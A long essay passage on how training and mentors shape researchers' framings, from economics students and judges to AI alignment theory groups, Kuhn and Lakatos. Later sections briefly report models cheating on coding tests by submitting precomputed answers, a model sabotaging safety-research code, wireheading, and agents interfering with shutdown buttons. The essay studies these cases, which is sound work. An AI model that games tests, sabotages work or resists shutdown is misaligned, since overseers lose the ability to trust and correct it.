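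Swedish universities come closest to assigning students to fields by chance. Many programmes draw lots when applicants tie at the cutoff. Bengtsson and Engström (2026), in *The Cascade Identity*, linked these draws to tax records of charitable donations. Admission to business, a category that includes economics, raised the chance of giving by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. They call this precisely zero, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of 3, which is a wide range given that only about 10 percent of the sample gave.

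Admission to teaching or medicine raised the chance of giving by almost 6 percentage points. The training may not explain this increase, since doctors may have more money to give and many people who lost the teaching lottery probably did not go to university. But if it does, teachers could end up more generous than business graduates without business courses making anyone less generous. Frank and colleagues' comparison of older and younger students suggested the same thing.

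### Beliefs change more than generosity does

Selfishness is only loosely related to framing. A student can remain as generous as ever and still learn to see unemployment mainly as a question of incentives. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics students*, surveyed more than 500 students and found that those in economics were more self-interested from the first year. But only the senior economics students were more likely than others to think that higher unemployment benefits make people unwilling to work. Selection seems to explain the difference in preferences, and training the difference in beliefs, though here too the first-year and senior students were different people.

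Girardi's *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* describes a study of intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that found no significant effect on students' preferences or policy views, perhaps because a semester is too short to change them.

The effect is easier to see over a whole degree. *Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) uses surveys in which about 300,000 students at 477 US colleges answered the same questions at entry and graduation. The table gives the percentage who agreed with three statements.

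| Statement | Economics and business, entry to graduation | Social sciences, entry to graduation | Gap at entry | Gap at graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy people should pay a larger share of taxes | 51.9 to 47.8 | 61.9 to 66.7 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| A national health care plan is needed | 63.3 to 57.1 | 72.5 to 75.0 | 9.2 | 17.9 |
| Abortion should be legal | 51.8 to 61.0 | 56.2 to 67.9 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

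About half of the final disagreement between the groups on taxes and health care existed at entry, and the other half appeared during college. On abortion, both groups became more liberal. Without a comparison group, a researcher might have concluded that economics and business courses caused that change in their students.

Students whose views were already shifting might also have changed majors to match. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer therefore adjusted for students' politics, life goals and intended major at entry. They estimate that studying economics or business instead of the humanities or social sciences moves a student about 0.23 standard deviations to the right, roughly two-thirds of the gap between new students from New York and those from Texas. An unmeasured difference between the students would have to be implausibly large to reverse this result.

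Their other test is harder to interpret. When colleges suddenly added places in business and economics, enrolment in those subjects rose by about 4 percentage points and graduates' average politics moved right by 0.05 standard deviations. But if 4 percent of students each moved right by 0.23 standard deviations, the average would move by only about 0.01, so something else must have changed at those colleges too, perhaps the courses that other students took.

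Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer think the effect comes mainly from teaching. Changes in the politics of a student's classmates made little difference, but humanities and social science students moved further left in departments with more left-leaning staff, though they had started no further left than students elsewhere.

Economics students may also be unaware of how much they rely on authority. In an experiment reported in *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025), 2,735 economics students in ten countries rated their agreement with various statements. Students agreed less when a statement was attributed to a non-mainstream author, or to no one, than when it was attributed to a mainstream author, according to *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance*, a summary by the Luxembourg research institute LISER. Yet 67 percent of the students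 said they judged arguments only on their substance.

Each student saw a randomly chosen name, so the names caused the drop. This supports the middle version of the thesis, that researchers are mostly unaware of what shapes their judgement. The bias was more than twice as large among doctoral students as among the others, but this could be due to either training or selection, because people who distrust mainstream economics may be less likely to start a doctorate in it.

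### Two weeks of economics for judges

The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to people already established in another profession. It ran from 1976 to 1998, with much of its money coming from business and conservative foundations, and almost half of US federal judges attended. The course lasted two weeks and was held at a beachside hotel, with lecturers including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, examined how the judges' work changed afterwards.

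Judges who wanted to learn economics may have differed from those who did not, so Ash and colleagues mainly compared judges who all attended at some point. The institute accepted judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places. Suppose two judges on the same court both want to attend, but one gets a place in 1979 and the other has to wait until 1981. If only the first judge's rulings change in 1980, an interest in economics cannot explain the difference, because both had it. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the two judges will have heard similar ones.

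Ash and colleagues measured how close each opinion came to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence", using a program that places words with related meanings close together. After the course, judges' opinions moved toward these terms by about 0.3 standard deviations, and by about half a standard deviation in the years before 1987, when the ideas were newer to lawyers. The judges did not start to use more statistical language, so they seem to have picked up the concepts of economics without its quantitative methods.

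Their decisions changed too. Appeals judges became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, whose regulations law-and-economics scholars had criticised. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The course did not emphasise criminal law, so judges may have applied an idea from elsewhere in economics to sentencing, much as students in Kuhn's account model new problems on solved ones. But economics could also have favoured less imprisonment, because prison is expensive and prisoners do little productive work. The increase is weaker evidence for this explanation because nobody could have predicted its direction.

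Ash and colleagues acknowledge that judges were already voting increasingly against the agencies in the three years before they took the course, which weakens the voting result. This earlier trend disappears in several variants of the analysis while the jump after the course remains, but some judges may have signed up because their views were changing. The language and voting results also don't hold when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year.

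Earlier versions of *Ideas Have Consequences* made larger claims. In one, Ash and colleagues reported that untrained judges picked up economics language from trained colleagues, but in the final version they report little sign of this. In the 2022 abstract, they also said that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. That analysis now rests on about 100 cases, most of its estimates are too imprecise to be useful, and the published abstract leaves it out.

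Commentators from opposite political camps accept the main findings but disagree about whether they are good news. *Ideas Have Consequences*, on the free-market economics site Econlib, says the course helped judges understand expert testimony and improve their rulings. *Right-Wing Economics Courses Are Molding the US Judiciary* (2025), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, presents the same results as the work of a conservative-leaning institute. The study cannot settle the disagreement, because a judge who has learned something true about the costs of regulation may vote the same way as one who has absorbed a bias against regulators. Any study of mentors will have the same difficulty, since good teaching is supposed to change people's minds.

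### From a course to a mentor

Training had the clearest effects on how people talked about problems and what they believed about policy, and little or no detectable effect on how generous they were. This fits the weak version of the thesis, that training shapes what people notice, better than it fits the old complaint that studying economics makes people selfish. The evidence on decisions comes mostly from the judges and is surprisingly strong for a two-week course. Federal judges have life tenure and did not need the lecturers' approval, whereas a doctoral student spends years with a supervisor and needs a reference at the end, and so has more reason to adopt the supervisor's view, or at least appear to.

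Apprenticeship might therefore have a larger effect than a course, but selection is probably stronger too. The institute admitted judges in the order they applied, whereas a mentor may interview students and turn away those who see the problem differently. Lecturers also state most of their ideas openly, so we learn little from these studies about the unspoken assumptions that Polanyi thought apprentices pick up by imitation. The change in the judges' language eventually faded, but an apprentice who stays in the mentor's field will keep hearing the same terms.

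None of these studies followed researchers through an apprenticeship. Pierre Azoulay, Christopher Liu and Toby Stuart came closer in 2017 with a study of young biomedical scientists. They reasoned that people choose an adviser for a few important reasons and are then exposed to attitudes that played no part in that choice. Scientists whose advisers held patents became more likely to patent their own work. Patents are easy to count but are weak evidence of how a scientist frames a research problem.

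In a direct test, researchers would ask applicants to write down what they think the main problem is and what would solve it, assign them to mentors by lottery, and ask again a year or two later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, about the size of the change in the judges' votes, they would need roughly 64 students in each of two groups. Few mentors train that many in a career, so each group would have to combine students from many mentors.

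## Mentors, jargon and model problems in AI alignment theory

People who join a small AI alignment theory group have usually already read and liked the mentor's work, so the effects of training are as hard to separate from those of selection here as they are in economics.

### From forum reader to fellow

Newcomers usually begin by reading LessWrong, a public forum where researchers post much of their work, or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who want to join the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. Anyone can read the posts and the arguments underneath them, though, so a beginner on LessWrong may see several objections to a post along with the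 post itself. The beginners Fleck described learned their science from popular books that left out the doubts.

Many readers then apply for a fellowship. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in Berkeley and London for 10 to 12 weeks, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest programme so far. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Of the 687 who chose the theory track, 36 received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 may have gone on to do other kinds of work.

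MATS now pays fellows $19,200 and gives them free housing. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80 percent of recent applicants succeeded. Three-quarters of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

MATS compares choosing a mentor to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants and mentors rank each other, and the programme uses both rankings to match them. According to an internal analysis by MATS (2026), staff also screen applicants with a "ToC alignment" score. "ToC" presumably means "theory of change", an applicant's account of how the research would reduce the risks from AI. References from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did. Fellows therefore probably share part of a framing with their mentors before they arrive, so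 one cannot tell from their later work how much the mentors added.

Of the 123 former fellows who answered a MATS survey in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The sample is small and probably skewed towards the more successful fellows, but a mentor's good opinion still seems to matter a lot to fellows, whatever they learn.

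For its theory track, MATS looks for people who will work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". The track's mentors include Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and staff of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley. Fellows at ARC work in its office and choose a project with their mentor, based on ARC's research goals and their own preferences. The track lists no stream on natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda or shard theory, so newcomers to those subjects have to find training elsewhere.

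### Four groups and the problems they set

John Wentworth thinks the world leads very different minds to use certain of the same concepts, which he calls *natural abstractions*. If he is right, researchers could look through the concepts inside an AI system, find one that makes a good goal and direct the system's planning towards it. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, covers some of his earlier examples, including how *E. coli* bacteria find sugar and in what sense a financial market is an agent.

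In *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly updates, he uses the example of a gas in a box. Every collision between two molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an observer who started with measurements accurate to one part in ten billion would lose track of a molecule after about ten collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Only a few facts about the gas remain useful for prediction, such as its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This would be equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine.

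From examples like this, Wentworth derived what he calls the Telephone Theorem, under which information can travel far in space or time only if something approximately conserves it. He and David Lorell later defined a *natural latent*, a summary that you can work out from each of many separate parts of a system, as you can estimate a gas's temperature from either half of the box. Once you know the summary, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the others. They are now looking for what Wentworth calls the next foothold. Natural latents may show which variables belong in a high-level law, for example, but not what the law is.

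*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique by other researchers, says most of the definitions, theorems and proofs are informal, so readers can easily mistake a conjecture for a result. One reader of *The Plan* thinks concepts such as love and humour may be natural only to minds built like ours. The reader also compares Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Relying on a single model problem carries this risk, since a theory that fits gases well may fit little else.

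For its first model problem, in 2021, ARC asked readers to imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The system might know this, but people watching the screen would still see a diamond. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report what it knew, even when people could not check the answer. It called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

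Newcomers could work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) as a two-player game. One player proposed a training method, and the other described a case in which it would reward the system for saying what people expected to hear. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals in early 2022. It received 197 and awarded prizes to 32, but nobody solved the problem.

ARC then turned to the more basic question of how to explain what a neural network does well enough to predict its behaviour without running it. According to ARC, a "Matching Sampling Principle" has led to many new problems, and ARC has started a public contest on neural networks with random weights, in which entrants estimate each network's average output. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants a method that uses the network's structure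 instead and is at least as accurate for the same amount of computing.

A single artificial neuron shows the difference between calculating an average output and estimating it by sampling. Suppose the neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the input is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Calculus gives the average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 sampled inputs will typically be off by about 0.06, and one from 10,000 inputs by about 0.006. But in a large network, the outputs of earlier neurons depend on one another in complicated ways, and nobody knows how to do the same calculation.

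Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned as its executive director in 2026. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if its approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to prove guarantees about agents that learn. Her terms include *traps* (mistakes an agent cannot undo), *regret* (how much worse an agent does than if it had known its environment from the start) and *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel for agents in worlds too complicated for them to model fully.

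A simple problem shows why she wanted a new theory. An agent can bet $1 on each bit in a long sequence or decline to bet. Every even-numbered bit is 0, but the odd ones come from a process the agent cannot model. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis about the whole sequence, and all its hypotheses may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider every probability distribution in which the even bits are 0 and judge each strategy by its worst result. It bets only on the even bits, because betting on an odd bit could lose $1, and it earns $50 from 100 bits. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published bounds on the regret of agents of this general kind. Newcomers need a lot of mathematics before they can contribute, which keeps the group small.

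Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed *shard theory* in 2022. They proposed that training leaves a system with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. Their model problem was also about diamonds. In an older version, the task was to specify the goal of an AI system that makes as many diamonds as possible. Turner asked what sequence of training experiences would make a system care about diamonds at all, even if it might also care about other things.

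In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, so no single goal described its behaviour well. Turner has since joined Google DeepMind and works mostly on experiments. Shard theory has lasted better as a way of talking about trained systems than as a research programme.

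The table sets the groups against Kuhn's four components and Fleck's inner circle of specialists.

| | Wentworth | ARC | Kosoy | Turner and Pope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizations | Telephone Theorem | Matching Sampling Principle | Choose the best worst case | Reward strengthens what led to it |
| Models | Distance filters out detail | A network's behaviour always has an explanation | An agent smaller than its world | Values as many shards |
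| Values | Holds for any mind | Works even when people cannot check | Proof | Fits how training works |
| Model problem | Gas in a box | Diamond in a vault, then random networks | Partly predictable environments | Training a system to value diamonds |
| Inner circle | Wentworth and Lorell | ARC's staff | Kosoy and a few collaborators | Turner, Pope and Turner's MATS fellows |

All four share an outer circle of forum readers and applicants, many of whom read more than one group's work. Still, the same word or example can lead to different questions. ARC asks how anyone would know whether the diamond is still there, while shard theorists ask how a system might come to want diamonds. In ELK, "latent" describes knowledge that a system doesn't report, and in Wentworth's work it describes a variable that summarises other variables. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, by a newcomer to Wentworth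 and Lorell's work, remarks on the "kind of funny way they throw around the word". People may be most likely to notice a group's vocabulary before they get used to it.

The groups are small even by Kuhn's standards. *Theory*, part of a review of AI safety research, lists only ten papers under agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are) and four on how a system that modifies itself might stay aligned.

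### Does training give an AI system an objective?

For years, many alignment researchers asked what objective training would give an AI system. The question presupposed that the system would have one, as did much of their vocabulary. *Outer alignment* meant choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and *inner alignment* meant getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than a different one. If training produces a bundle of habits rather than an objective, every answer of the form "its objective will be X" is wrong.

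Turner became known for theorems about systems that maximise an objective. But in a conversation on AXRP (2021), he called objective maximisation "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing a well-aligned system. He made the full argument the following year in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how well it did. A standard textbook defines this as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Many readers conclude that a very capable system trained this way will want reward. It might then seize the button that delivers it and ignore the task. Researchers call this *wireheading*.

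Turner asked what reward does inside the training process. In a simple example of the kind of method he had in mind, a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training adjusts the number θ. If the robot picks up the trash and receives reward R, θ rises by α × R × (1 − p), where α sets the size of the training steps. If θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. With α = 1, a reward of 1 then raises θ to 0.5 and p to about 0.62, while a reward of 2 raises θ to 1 and p to about 0.73. The reward determines how much the robot changes, but the formula doesn't require the robot to represent the reward, let alone want it.

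He therefore suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in the bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because it has never learned to care about updating its cognition. The word "reward" makes it seem obvious that the robot would want to press the button.

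The usual counterargument is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things. Also, if a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

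Turner says he had believed the standard view: "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it." He credits Pope with challenging his implicit assumptions in many conversations. This supports the middle version of the thesis, that researchers are mostly unaware of what their training has given them, though it is one person's account of a change he was pleased with. His case also counts against the strong version, because he reached the alternative despite being trained in the old framing, and he needed a colleague's questions more than a new theory.

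*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a notice from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, summarises Turner's next step. A common strategy was to capture what people want in a formula, train a system on it and make the formula the system's only goal. He argued that each part of this plan contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

In 2024 Turner extended the complaint to many other terms, including "agent", "goal", "optimizer" and "utility". He borrowed Drew McDermott's 1976 warning to AI researchers that a programmer who names part of a program "understand" has assumed what the program was supposed to show. McDermott suggested naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands anything. Turner also said that much of the argument that advanced AI could cause accidents consisted of word games.

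Few of the people who replied defended the terms, but many rejected the conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, pointed out that a well-known argument for such accidents is no weaker if you replace "reward" with "whatever led to reinforcement". Replacing a word like this is a good way to test whether an argument depends on it. Another reader worried about having to add a caveat to every use of "expectation", which has an exact meaning in probability theory. A third thought definitions would not help much, since people often use a word sensibly but define it badly. This reader suggested asking for a concrete example and checking the argument against it. Kuhn made a similar point with his story about swans and geese.

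In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his original argument to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, as in the trash example. Other systems predict how much reward each plan will bring and choose the best plan. Critics said that reward is the target of such a system's planning, and that some earlier writers on AI risk had these systems in mind. The old question made more sense for the systems some of its authors imagined than for the ones companies later built.

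The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both views. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that recent models often cheated on certain programming tasks. One model was asked to write a faster program, but instead found the answer the scoring software had already computed and submitted it. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The models METR tested sometimes made that choice, but rarely did on many other tasks. By 2026 Christiano thought recent evidence had made reward-seeking systems look more likely, though he was not sure that more training would reliably produce them.

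An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 fits Turner's account better. Researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. They then repeated the training with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Training rewarded much the same actions both times, so knowing which actions were rewarded was not enough to predict what the model would learn.

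Turner was right that a system need not acquire the objective its designers reward, or any single objective. He was too confident that reward-seeking was unlikely. He shifted the question to which behaviour a reward strengthens and how far that behaviour spreads, and this question has lasted better than his forecast because researchers can test it.

### What outsiders have found

In a 2024 study of AI safety from outside the field, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors described a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, that grew out of effective altruism and the study of threats to human survival. They looked at how it sustains itself through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, moral conviction and claims to knowledge support each other in a way Fleck would have recognised. But they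 did not follow newcomers' beliefs over time, so they could not show that anyone's framing changed.

In a larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort papers into AI safety, which they associate with losing control of powerful systems, and AI ethics, which they associate with present harms such as bias. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, well above the share expected by chance. About 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

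The separation is less complete than these figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had matched keywords from both fields. The study did not include preprints or forum posts, so it covers little of alignment theory. It also cannot show whether people avoid the other field because of their training or chose their training because they had no interest in the other field.

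Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) come closer to examining framings in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews and experiments. Technical researchers tended to value such evidence less and collaborated across disciplines less often. Many participants also reported tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors. This fits the weak version of the thesis, that training shapes what researchers notice, but the survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether training caused the differences.

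In 2026 a researcher posted online a table of 323 events in the history of AI safety. In this table, the share of events classed as "Foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations, fell mainly because other kinds of events increased. The category accounts for six of the nine events in 2005–2013 (67 percent) and about five of the 82 in 2024–2026 (6 percent), leaving out grants and other funding in the later period. The compiler searched recent years more thoroughly, so any comparison between periods is uncertain.

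### Is the field pre-paradigmatic?

Researchers in alignment theory often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term borrowed from Kuhn. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, writes in *Pre-paradigmatic* that these researchers still broadly agree on which phenomena and problems they want a paradigm for, but disagree about what to do next.

Adam Shimi, who later ran a programme called Refine for people with new approaches, argued against settling on one paradigm too early. He compared the field with complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. A trained reader there can place a new result without knowing who wrote it, whereas on the Alignment Forum Shimi's best clue to where a post fitted was the author's name. But he thought a single paradigm would do harm, because researchers who built it around an abstraction such as agency might need decades to get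 anything useful from it. They might also leave out something important if they fixed a definition of the alignment problem now. He suggested that authors say what they mean by "AI" and by "well-behaved", so that readers could compare proposals from different groups. Some readers doubted that anyone wanted to force a paradigm, and Shimi answered that he had mostly heard the idea in private conversations.

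Wentworth advised newcomers to put a lot of effort into explaining their "frames", tools and strategy because, without a paradigm, they cannot assume that other researchers share their frames. He regarded these explanations as a step toward a paradigm.

Thomas Kwa replied that this misreads Kuhn. In *Structure*, a paradigm wins by solving problems that people in the field already consider urgent, not by averaging everyone's frames. Kwa advised researchers to find out which problems people with other approaches think are important and solve some of those, using whatever frame they like.

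Kwa is closer to Kuhn's text. Bernoulli did not have to persuade other mathematicians to share his picture of water, because he could calculate how fast it leaves a tank. But Kwa's advice works only if the groups agree on some problems and can recognise a solution. A proof about infra-Bayesian agents may impress Kosoy's collaborators but leave someone who trains language models unsure what it has solved. Wentworth's advice helps here, because readers need to understand a frame to see why a result within it matters.

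Their dispute also shows how poorly Kuhn's picture of normal science fits this field. Physics students learn from problems with known solutions. Alignment theorists can borrow a solved problem from elsewhere, as Wentworth does with the gas, but nobody had solved ELK when newcomers began to work on it, so they learned from a list of failed attempts. Nickles faulted Kuhn's exemplars for including only successes. ELK has the opposite fault, because people who practise on it learn to spot what is wrong with a proposal but have few examples of one that works.

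The field has few textbooks, so nobody has merged the groups' claims into one system and dropped the awkward ones. The groups also argue in public. The physicists Kuhn describes seldom discuss their basic assumptions, but Wentworth tells newcomers to write theirs down, and critics reply in the comments. This should make people more aware of their framings than the middle version predicts. But they can write down only the assumptions they have noticed, and Turner didn't notice his during his doctorate.

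### Working apart from universities

Most of these theorists work outside universities, and Transformer reports several reasons. Academics long treated worries about advanced AI as fringe. Publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. People who know one another can also work together more quickly. Alex Altair, who recently screened applicants for Dovetail, found it much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

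Critics think this speed has drawbacks. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. Other researchers compare work on scheming AI systems to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. They worry about groupthink because a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AI systems to scheme wrote most of the papers on it.

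Outside checks seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. This was a pilot study in which one person did the coding, and the papers came from experimental areas. Theorists have less need for replication, since a reader can check a proof directly, but they need outsiders' opinions on whether the proof concerns the right problem.

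The case for speed is also weaker for theoretical research. A three-month delay matters much less to someone proving a theorem that should hold for any model than to someone testing a model that will soon be out of date. MATS tells theory applicants to expect results to take longer. Theorists who believe advanced AI is very close may still feel they cannot spare three months.

The computer scientist David Krueger has asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish in the usual places. They told him that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, that they were too busy, and that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Training and hired help can solve the first two problems. The third answer is more worrying, because close colleagues are least likely to question an assumption they share.

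## How researchers come to notice and change an inherited framing

After a colleague repeatedly questioned the assumption that training gives an AI system an objective, Alex Turner dropped it. Researchers may also notice a framing when their results stop fitting it, or when they have to explain their work to people from another field. None of this happens reliably, especially in small theoretical groups.

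### When results stop fitting

Kuhn thought that researchers have little reason to examine what they learned in training until something goes wrong. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *Structure*, he says that a discovery begins when someone notices an *anomaly*, a result that violates the expectations behind normal research. Researchers then explore the anomaly until they have adjusted the theory so that they would expect the result.

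In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays when he saw a chemically coated screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus. He spent seven weeks investigating and found that the cause travelled in straight lines, cast shadows and was not deflected by magnets. At least one other investigator had already seen such a glow but discovered nothing from it. Lord Kelvin at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax, although no accepted theory ruled them out. Kuhn thinks they violated an expectation built into the equipment, because physicists across Europe used cathode-ray tubes on the assumption that they knew what the tubes emitted. Some now had to shield their apparatus with lead and repeat old experiments.

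Standard tests can also hide an anomaly. Eighteenth-century chemists judged the quality of air by mixing two volumes with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the gas that remained. Oxygen left about as much gas as ordinary air did, so both Priestley and Lavoisier at first took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four volumes of nitric oxide instead of one, and almost nothing remained, whereas ordinary air would have left more than four volumes. The usual proportions gave misleading results only for oxygen, which none of the chemists had expected to exist.

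Most anomalies lead nowhere, and Kuhn thought a scientist who stopped to examine every one would seldom get much done. He found no general rule for which ones matter. Some matter because they call a basic law into question, and others because they get in the way of something practical, as errors in astronomy did when people wanted a better calendar. If the best people in a field fail to resolve an anomaly for long enough, more of them turn to it and try increasingly different repairs, until they no longer agree on what the theory is. Kuhn called this a crisis. Scientists in a crisis argue about fundamentals and even turn to philosophy, so they start stating assumptions they had never needed to state.

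Even then, researchers may not give up the assumptions. Kuhn doubted that anomalies alone make scientists reject a paradigm, because they can always modify it, and he thought they would keep doing so until they had an alternative. He predicted that philosophers would likewise modify their usual picture of science to accommodate the historical cases he had collected, which were anomalies for it.

The discovery of nuclear fission shows how long researchers can resist a result they have obtained themselves. From 1934, chemists and physicists bombarded uranium with neutrons. They expected products almost as heavy as uranium, so they chose chemical tests for heavy elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann thought they had made radium and added barium to the solution to help extract it. They then could not separate the radioactive product from the barium. In 1939, after nearly five years of this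 work, they wrote that as chemists they ought to call the product barium, but that as "nuclear chemists" with close ties to physics they could not bring themselves to contradict everything known about the nucleus. Uranium has 92 protons and barium has 56, so the uranium nucleus would have to break nearly in half. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how it could do so within weeks of hearing about the result.

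Hahn and Strassmann could state the conclusion that their framing ruled out and explain what ruled it out, which counts against the strong version of the thesis. But they took a long time to reach this point, and they had a radioactive sample that behaved like barium every time they tested it.

### Substitutes for experiments

Alignment theorists seldom have anything so stubborn to deal with. They can sometimes find a counterexample instead, but people can explain away counterexamples too.

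The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a classic account of this in *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as articles in 1963–64. Leonhard Euler had noticed that if you subtract the number of edges of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) from the number of corners, then add the number of faces, you get 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. One response was to say that a picture frame isn't a proper polyhedron. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". It protects the formula much as a physician could protect a definition of syphilis by saying that a patient who doesn't fit it has something else.

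Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had proved the formula by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest out flat. You can do this with a cube but not with a picture frame, because of the hole. Mathematicians who used the proof had been assuming, many without noticing, that every polyhedron can be flattened this way. Once the counterexample showed that something was wrong, the proof helped them find this assumption.

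Alignment theorists have used failed attempts in a similar way. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a goal that would make an AI system shut down when someone pressed a button, but not try to prevent or cause the pressing. They could not find one that worked. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems showing that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. To prove a theorem like this, researchers have to list their assumptions, and anyone who wants a different conclusion has to reject one of them.

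Thornley gave up *completeness*, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If you were exactly indifferent between becoming a teacher and becoming a lawyer, an extra dollar for one would make you prefer it. For most people it would not, because they have no preference between the two but are not exactly indifferent either. Thornley proposed building agents that similarly lack a preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, so that a small advantage gives them no reason to touch the button. Theorists had taken completeness from decision theory, where it is a standard axiom, and the repeated failures gave them a reason to question it.

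But a proof can expose only the assumptions used in it. It cannot show whether theorists are right to describe future AI systems as agents with preferences. To judge that, they need to look at real systems, which are easy to interpret in more than one way. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 understood human values quite well, and that this counted against earlier warnings about how hard it would be to specify what people want. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, replied that they had always expected capable systems to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting a system to act on them. Both sides accepted what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about what people had predicted in the earlier warnings.

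Astronomers had calculated where Mercury should be, so they could not have had this argument about it. Theorists could get closer to the astronomers' position by writing down what they expect a new system to do, and what would surprise them, before it appears. The dispute over whether training produces reward-seeking systems became easier to investigate once Turner defined what such a system would do.

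### Learning from people in other fields

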